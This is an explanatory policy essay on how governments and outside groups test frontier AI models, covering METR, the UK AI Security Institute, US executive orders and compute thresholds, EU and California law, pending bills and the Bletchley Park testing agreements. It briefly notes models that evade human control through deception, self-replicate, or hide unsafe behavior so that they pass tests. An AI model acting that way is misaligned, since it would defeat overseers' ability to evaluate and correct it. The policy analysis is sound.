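METR, as ARC Evals is now called, has unusually strict funding rules. It relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. UK AISI is one of its funders. But METR accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, and it needs their permission to test unreleased models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described the organization's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and said that METR did not yet have formal commitments on access.

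METR (2026) had much deeper access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, as it had in an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

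An approval right like this could seriously weaken an evaluation. METR's Lucas Sato said the organization had cut three things from its GPT-5 report, namely details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report not intended as formal oversight. This is some evidence that OpenAI used its power lightly, but the account comes from METR, whose report was under review, and a list of deletions cannot show what a tester chose not to write. METR had accepted a limit on publication and got access that an outsider would not have had. Its reports are still worth reading, and the disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust them.

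A contractor that tests models for the government may hesitate to report serious flaws if it hopes to work for the developer later. Such work already existed, since OpenAI had paid security experts to test GPT-4. The Taskforce applied the department's conflict-of-interest policy to its appointments, according to its first report, but neither of the 2023 reports explained what partner organizations had to disclose about their other clients.

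Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would have left the Taskforce with very few partners. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Christiano, an advisory board member, had co-founded ARC, where ARC Evals began, and had once led a team at OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, who ran the Trail of Bits project, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a coding model, while at OpenAI. These people were useful partly because they had seen how developers work. A more practical rule would require contractors to name their clients and bar them from testing a model whose developer is currently paying them. METR's policy of disclosing unresolved conflicts of interest in the report itself would be a good example to follow.

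Governments do not need fees from AI developers, but they may want their investment. On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute. In the same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services and science, and said it would seek more agreements with leading companies. If British agencies come to rely on Anthropic's models, the government will be a customer of the company while also being one of the bodies that test its models.

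Some evidence suggests that the wish for investment did not silence the testers. On the day of the Anthropic announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He was speaking of all the models together, so the finding did not embarrass any one company. He also assured his audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access". A damaging result about one company's model, just as that company was deciding whether to build a data center in Britain, would be a much harder test of the institute's willingness to speak openly.

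### The case for state testers

The strongest argument for government testing is that some of it requires classified knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon, an examiner has to know what a good answer looks like. Michelle Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that only governments could run national security evaluations. She argued that private testers lacked the necessary information and might face legal trouble for doing such work. The Taskforce had connections to national security officials through its advisory board, which included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser.

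The Taskforce had hired two private organizations, Trail of Bits to work on cyber risk and Gryphon Scientific to work on biology, so "only governments" goes too far. Organizations outside government can also keep secrets. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), from the nonprofit METR, describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

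Defenders of state testing can reply that METR's system protects what developers tell METR but does not give it access to what an intelligence agency knows about a hostile state's weapons program. That is a good reason for a government to run the fairly small class of tests in which the questions or correct answers are themselves state secrets, but not for it to test a model's careers advice or its ability to copy itself. For those tests, Mian made a different argument, telling MPs that the science of evaluation was so new that there was an extremely strong case for public funding. Such funding could also go to universities and nonprofits.

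The Ada Lovelace Institute's more basic objection was that UK AISI could neither compel a company to hand over a model nor block a release. The think tank compared this to testing new drugs by standards the pharmaceutical company had set, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to give UK AISI and other regulators legal powers to compel access to models and block releases.

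Companies may be more open with the institute because it has no legal power to punish them. The department had hoped that it could act as a "trusted intermediary" between developers and governments. This may work well when a company wants help finding flaws, but it is less likely to work when the findings could delay a valuable product. Institute leaders Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung nevertheless welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. In *Our First Year*, they called it a critical step toward "the power and independence required" for the institute's work.

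State testing also requires a good deal of trust, because the public cannot check a secret test with an unpublished result. The department had promised "publicly accountable evaluations", and Mian acknowledged the tension, saying the government wanted to do as much as possible in the open. Keeping the questions secret is justified because it stops developers from training for the test, but that reason alone does not justify withholding the score.

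### What changed with the name

The clearest change in February 2025 was that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its 2023 founding paper had listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the subjects it would evaluate. Clifford had told MPs that he considered bias a safety risk. In a letter to the chair of the same parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a program called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

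The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The institute was also to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on dual-use science, and to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. Kyle said the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies. The institute's remit still included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

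Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. Both statements were largely true of the weapons and cyber research, but not of bias, which had featured in one of the summit demonstrations. The shift away from bias had begun before the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. The section on priorities in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written under the old name, mentioned manipulation, unsafe advice, criminal misuse and social destabilization, but not bias.

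Khlaaf, by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was worried about the closer links with defense. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own, and that superficial testing could give them official approval for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". That would be difficult for the UK institute, which needed the companies' cooperation to access their unreleased models.

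## The duty to report test results: the US executive order and its successors

The British institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed to provide it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to give the government the results of their red-teaming, but it did not clearly require them to do any red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later.

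### Which models the order covered

The Biden administration called the models that most concerned it "dual-use foundation models". Under section 3(k) of the order, such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and people can use it in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples:

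- making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous abilities. This was realistic, because Britain's Taskforce and its partners had easily broken such safeguards.

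The definition was hard to apply, however, because it depended on what a model could do. A company would have to test its model to find out whether the order applied, and a company that had never tested whether its model could help with bioweapons could honestly say that it knew of no such ability. There was also no agreed score for a high level of performance. The administration partly addressed these problems by extending the reporting duty to "potential" dual-use models, including those a company only intended to build. It also set a temporary threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, until the Commerce Department chose something better.

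### A duty to test, or only to disclose?

Section 4.2(a)(i) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring companies to report three kinds of information. The first was their current and planned training of dual-use models, including how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers. The second was who held the model weights and what security measures protected them. The third, under clause (C), was how any dual-use model they had developed performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" and what they had done to reduce the risks.

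The testing in clause (C) was supposed to follow guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, but NIST had not written any yet. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of exploits for them
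- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility of self-replication or propagation

The list is close to the one in the White House commitments of July 2023, but shorter. It omits bias and discrimination, which makes sense in an order based on national defense powers. It also omits deception and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is odder because the order's own definition of a dangerous model includes them all. A company that had tested whether its model could help someone make nerve agents could apparently have left the results out of its interim report.

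The interim rule covered only testing "that the company has conducted", and nothing else in the subsection required companies to conduct any. A company that trained a model above the threshold without red-teaming it would still have had to tell the government about the training and the security of the weights. If asked for red-team results, it could truthfully have answered that it had none.

The long-term rule is more naturally read as a duty to disclose test results than as a duty to run tests. A government would normally state outright a duty to run expensive tests, and the order described NIST's guidelines as a way "to enable" developers to red-team. The rule could be read more strictly, because once NIST had issued its guidance, companies would have had to report their models' performance in testing based on that guidance, which is hard to do without running the tests. The Commerce Department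 might have written its regulations on that basis.

Even so, an empty answer would have embarrassed a company that had publicly promised to red-team its models, and officials would have learned which developers to worry about. But a company that tests thoroughly finds more problems to report, so nervous lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look for them. The order attached no penalty to a bad result, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because a written record of a known danger could matter later in a lawsuit.

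The order also let companies choose their testers, and it required them to report the results to the federal government but not to the public. It did not make release conditional on the results, so a company could have reported that its model gave real help with a biological weapon and released the model the next day without breaching section 4.2.

### The 10^26 threshold

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23.

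There is a simple rule for estimating the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training data, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations for each parameter.

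In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and that it had trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches Meta's own figure and is 38% of the threshold. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. One of the most capable models of 2024, whose weights anyone could download, therefore fell below the order's reporting threshold. Meta might still have had to report if it was planning a model above it.

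The administration evidently set the threshold for the next generation of models. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The high threshold spared universities and small companies any paperwork and gave the government notice of new models before they existed. It also exempted models already in use, as the July commitments had.

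Companies also had to report large computing clusters, meaning those in a single data center with fast connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard chip for training AI at the time. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster runs at full speed the whole time.

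Compute appeals to regulators because a company can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had used, but it performed about as well as Meta's model on many benchmarks. LawAI, a legal research group, calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" for deciding which models a law should cover, with capability evaluations as a promising complement. The order came close to combining the two, with a definition based on capability and a threshold based on compute, but in practice only the threshold could be applied without argument.

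The threshold for biological models was probably lower because they are smaller. A model trained on proteins needs far less data than a chatbot, and a much larger share of what it learns bears on biology. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, had 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the biological threshold and 1% of the general one.

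A drafting flaw left it unclear whether the order's compute threshold or its definition should prevail for some smaller biological models. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens of DNA, would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations to train, which exceeds the threshold. But it would have fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters that the definition required.

### The guidance that was supposed to follow

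The administration knew it was asking for test results before anyone had agreed on the tests, so Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to help develop them. NIST had to produce guidelines to enable developers, especially of dual-use models, to conduct red-teaming. It also had to launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities, with a focus on areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Finally, it had to help make available testbeds, which the order defined as facilities or mechanisms for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing".

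The Department of Energy had the same deadline to plan its own testbeds and evaluation tools. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could generate outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, so that they would not be out of date by the time they were ready. The department was a sensible choice because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and so has the classified knowledge that some of this testing requires.

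The order also told the Energy Department to consult private AI laboratories, academics, civil society and third-party evaluators as appropriate, and gave the Department of Homeland Security a similar instruction for its study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But a president cannot appropriate money by executive order, so the order could not itself provide funds to pay evaluators. The Energy Department had to carry out its plan only as far as the law and "available appropriations" allowed.

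NIST partly met the deadline. On 26 July 2024 it published a finished guide to managing the risks of generative AI and a first draft of guidelines, written by the new US AI Safety Institute, on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. A second draft of the guidelines followed in January 2025. They were still in draft when Trump revoked the order, so the interim list probably determined what companies had to report for most or all of the time the duty was in force.

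### The survey, the proposed rule and the legal objection

In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to leading developers, and the White House announced that they now had to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". The department has not published the answers, so there is no public record of how many companies reported tests or how serious the tests were.

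In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed to make the reporting permanent. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Owners of large computing clusters would have had a similar duty. The bureau would then have sent questions, including about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The proposal omitted the separate threshold for biological models.

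Quarterly reporting helps a government track what an industry is building, but it is a poor way to catch a dangerous model before release. A company that finished its tests and released a model in late January would not have had to file its next notification until 15 April, and its answers could have arrived a month or more after that. The bureau would probably have known from earlier notifications that the model was coming, but not what the tests had found.

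Opponents challenged the legal basis of the scheme. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry to meet national defense needs. At a March 2024 House hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", critics argued that Congress had meant the Act for shortages and emergencies, not to give the president a general power to supervise commercial software that the government was not trying to buy.

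The drafters seem to have expected this objection. Section 4.2 gives its purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense, which presents safety as a matter of supply. Defenders of the order could also point to section 705 of the Act, which lets the president collect information from companies. The Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries that matter to the military, such as shipbuilding and semiconductors.

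The reply is fairly strong for a survey of who is training large models and on what equipment. It is weaker for indefinite quarterly reports on whether a model can copy itself. Section 705 would not have supported a duty to run tests or a ban on releasing a model that failed them, which may be one reason the order required only disclosure. No court settled the question before the order was revoked.

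Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A second order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order. The Commerce Department had not finalized its reporting rule, so the revocation left companies with no standing duty to report test results.

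### Europe and California

Lawmakers elsewhere later wrote their own rules on testing and reporting. The table shows how each measure applies to a company that runs no tests.

| Measure | Models covered | A covered company that runs no tests | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports that it has no results | Revoked in January 2025 |
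| EU AI Act | Presumed to cover those above 10^25 operations | Breaks the law | Duties in effect since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Risks breaking its own published framework, if it is a large developer | In effect since January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Set by a classified cyber benchmark | Breaks no rule | In effect, with an unpublished framework |

The European Union's AI Act went furthest. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, although a company can contest this and the European Commission can designate smaller models. The largest version of Llama 3 was trained with almost four times that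 many operations, though this was well below the American threshold. Meta released it before the duties began, so the company has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

Providers have to give their evaluation results to the EU's AI Office on request. A July 2025 code of practice adds that signatories should generally use independent evaluators as well as their own staff, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified one. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

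A weakness of the European duty is that it requires tests that reflect the state of the art, and experts can disagree about what that is because the field has no settled methods. A company that ran no tests would clearly be in breach, but one that ran a few easy tests could argue that it had complied, and the Commission would need technical staff good enough to rebut that argument.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on public disclosure. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order, but also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were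 involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 closes much of the loophole in Biden's order, because a large developer cannot just report that it has no results. It must first publish a framework describing how it will assess its models, and it breaks the law if it doesn't do so. But the developer writes the framework itself and can choose undemanding tests. It may also truthfully report that no third-party evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation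 of frontier AI.

### Executive Order 14409: voluntary access and a secret benchmark

The Trump administration returned to testing in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models in May, but withdrew the draft hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. He signed a revised version on 2 June. It cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30, as Just Security reported, and added a clause ruling out any mandate.

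Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps to select these partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit.

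Biden's order required companies to describe the tests they had chosen to run. Trump's order makes participation voluntary, but companies that take part let government experts examine their models directly. This could be the better arrangement when a company has run no tests, since the government would not depend on the company's own work. However, Trump's order is much narrower. It has no equivalent provision for biological weapons, self-replication or deception, so a model could be dangerous in those ways without qualifying as covered.

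NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a government benchmark for measuring when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a better basis for review than Biden's order provided. A good capability test could catch a strong model that had used little compute, such as DeepSeek-V3. But a company can calculate its compute in advance, whereas it cannot predict its model's result on a classified test. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a sensible compromise, in which officials keep the red-teaming benchmarks secret but publish an evolving compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they are under review.

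The administration, by contrast, has not published its testing framework. It finished the framework by early August but planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, the same ones as in Britain, but it is hard to see why the rules of a voluntary program should be secret, particularly from companies deciding whether to join.

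The Congressional Research Service identified other gaps in the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money and left it unclear who would do the technical work. Companies that did participate could face probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results, so the government might still get much of the information that Biden had tried to make companies report.

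### How voluntary is it?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the model that METR evaluated that month, but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

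The center is a liberal advocacy group and a critic of the president, but OpenAI's own statements are good evidence that the government influenced the release. They are weaker evidence about the framework, which officials did not finish until August, but they show that an informal practice was already under way. A company that had just seen the government restrict a rival's models had strong reasons to agree to a request, whatever section 3(c) provided.

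An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration would have needed an existing statute, or a new one from Congress, to lawfully create a mandatory permit system, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt without one. Export controls already have a statute behind them, so they allowed the government to take a model off the market without a permit system, and therefore without any published standard that the model had failed. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to leaving such decisions to any president alone, even one it prefers, with no disclosure requirement or judicial review.

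*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in late September the White House announced a further executive order and a voluntary industry accord. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and the six companies involved have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

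### The bills before Congress

Only Congress can give federal testing rules a secure legal basis, and by early December 2026 it had not done so. Several bills would go well beyond disclosure. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department run a mandatory evaluation program for advanced AI. This would give the department's testbeds a much larger role than Biden's order did.

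In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan began with a long discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined a voluntary federal testing program with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. On 23 July 2026 they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

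Three stronger proposals were under discussion by 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

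The proposals differ over who would do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on independent verification organizations, which would create steady work for outside evaluators but raise the question of who pays them. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, even internal. Testing before internal deployment matters because a company can use a model in its own research months before releasing it to the public.

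The bills also differ in what happens after a test. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would require models to meet government standards and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under any of these bills, a company could hardly avoid testing by running no tests itself, since someone else would test its models.

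SAFE is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though its Republican support comes only from Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until the summer of 2028.

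## Testing before release: what was agreed at Bletchley Park

Some bills before Congress would have outsiders test an advanced model before its release. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies had agreed to work together voluntarily on such testing. By the following spring, critics were accusing three of the companies of breaking their promise. It is hard to judge whether they did, partly because people often confuse three products of the summit: a declaration by the countries attending, a statement on safety testing, and Sunak's speech.

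### The declaration and the testing statement

The European Union and 28 countries, including China, backed the declaration of 1 November, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). No company was a party to it. The countries affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure dangerous capabilities, and they put testing tools and public-sector expertise on their agenda for future work. They did not mention testing before release or government access to models. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the declaration was a communiqué and created no formal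 obligations.

The document on testing before release is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), issued on 2 November. It is the chair's account of a session on the summit's second day. It names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, as well as ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine companies, presumably because Google owns Google DeepMind.

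China is not on this list. Clifford told MPs that there had been no disagreement, and that Britain had always planned a session for "like-minded" countries only. He argued that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so there was little reason to discuss intrusive security testing together. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, pointed out that this could change, and it did within about a year, when anyone in the West could download DeepSeek-V3.

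The participants divided the work of testing as follows:

- Developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests.
- Governments recognize an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place for frontier models developed within their own countries.
- Governments plan, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own capacity for testing.
- Governments plan to share results with other countries where the model will be available, if they can do so safely.
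- Britain's new AI Safety Institute aims to have its evaluations ready in time for the models expected in 2024.

The statement comes closest to a commitment in its passage on governments, where the participants, including the companies, acknowledged that outside tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". But no company undertook to hand over any model, and the word "access" does not appear in the statement. The participants also did not agree how long testers would have, which version they would test, who could publish the results, or what would happen if the results were bad.

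The wording refers to models developed within a government's own country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies, so under this wording the US government was mainly responsible for arranging outside tests of their models, with Britain collaborating "as appropriate". Another clause preserved the right of countries where a model is in use to protect their citizens, but it gave them no right to test the model first.

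### How ministers described it

In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies. He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which goes beyond anything in the testing statement. His claim that only developers had tested the safety of new models until then was an exaggeration, since ARC and dozens of outside experts had tested GPT-4.

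The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), a press release from the same day, called the agreement "historic". It quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both welcomed the new institute, and Amodei said he looked forward to partnering closely with it, but neither promised to give it a model. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was more guarded than his hosts, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

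Six days later, Clifford told MPs that the agreement was non-binding. It was still unclear what the companies had agreed to do, and politicians and officials described it differently over the next seven months. The descriptions below come from Sunak's speech, two hearings of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

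| Date | Speaker | What the companies had agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Sunak | Work together with governments on testing new models before release |
| 8 November 2023 | Clifford | Work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release |
| 9 November 2023 | Ministers, in a written statement | "Support" appropriate independent testing of the next iteration of their models |
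| 13 December 2023 | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary | "Allow for pre-deployment testing" |
| May 2024 | Greg Clark, the committee's chair | "Submit new models to the AI Safety Institute" |

A company could honor the first description by helping to design a test, but to honor the last it would have to give the British government every new model. When an MP asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he referred her to the testing statement and said that in it they had agreed to access consistent with pre-deployment testing for national security risks. That is a generous reading, because the statement does not record such an agreement, though the companies may well have voiced it at the meeting.

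### The promises of June 2023

Three of the companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already made a more specific promise. Sunak announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), on 12 June, that they had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety work. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he obtained the promise from their chief executives at a meeting in Downing Street in May.

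The promise was for either "early" or "priority" access. "Early" access suggests that the government would see a model before its release, but "priority" access could mean only that government researchers would be first in the queue afterward. A company could therefore keep the promise without ever showing the government an unreleased model. Meta had not made the promise.

The negotiated wording left the technical details unsettled. TIME reported that a small team in Downing Street spent the following weeks trying to work out what the promise meant. British officials first asked for the model weights, which would have let them study a model's internal workings and run it on government computers secure enough for classified questions. The companies considered this unacceptable because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if they gave them to one government,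 other governments would ask for them too.

Officials then realized they could do most of the testing they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped their request for the model weights and privately conceded it had been a mistake. When Clifford told MPs in November that the government was not asking for the weights, he did not mention that it had already asked and been refused.

Some researchers still worried that a company hosting the tests on its own servers could watch them and use what it saw to make its model hide unsafe behavior and pass. The two sides settled on the logging-free access that Clifford later described to MPs. The companies also agreed not to make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

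At the time of the summit, the access agreements with the three companies were still "being negotiated", according to Clifford, who described them as very complex. A firm promise of access before release in the final versions would be the best evidence of what those companies owed the institute. It is not clear from the public record whether the final versions included one.

### The dispute of spring 2024

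In December 2023, Donelan told the committee that the institute had not yet tested the next generation of models because they weren't ready. On 17 April 2024, with new releases expected shortly, Clark asked her in the Commons whether the institute had had access to them and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement, but she declined to name the models because the information was "highly commercially sensitive" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024).

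Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give access to unreleased models. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) summarizes the report. Donelan's answer and Politico's report could both be true, since testing Gemini alone would have justified her claim.

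The Center for AI Safety, which had been one of the Taskforce's partners, went further in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share their models before deployment. It pointed to Anthropic's release of Claude 3, which it called the most powerful publicly available language model.

The committee wrote, more cautiously, that the suggestions, if true, would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust. By then the institute had published evaluations of five models, all of which were already publicly available. The committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found, and whether developers had made changes or declined to. It also wanted the government to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons. It believed a refusal would break the "reported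 agreement" at Bletchley Park. The word "reported" is significant because the committee had questioned both Clifford and Donelan about the agreement and still could not point to its terms.

The companies have a good case that they broke no published commitment. The testing statement contains no promise to submit a model, and it gives the main responsibility for outside evaluation to the government of the country where the developer works. The commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 also referred to evaluations by companies' "home governments". The US institute did not sign access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024.

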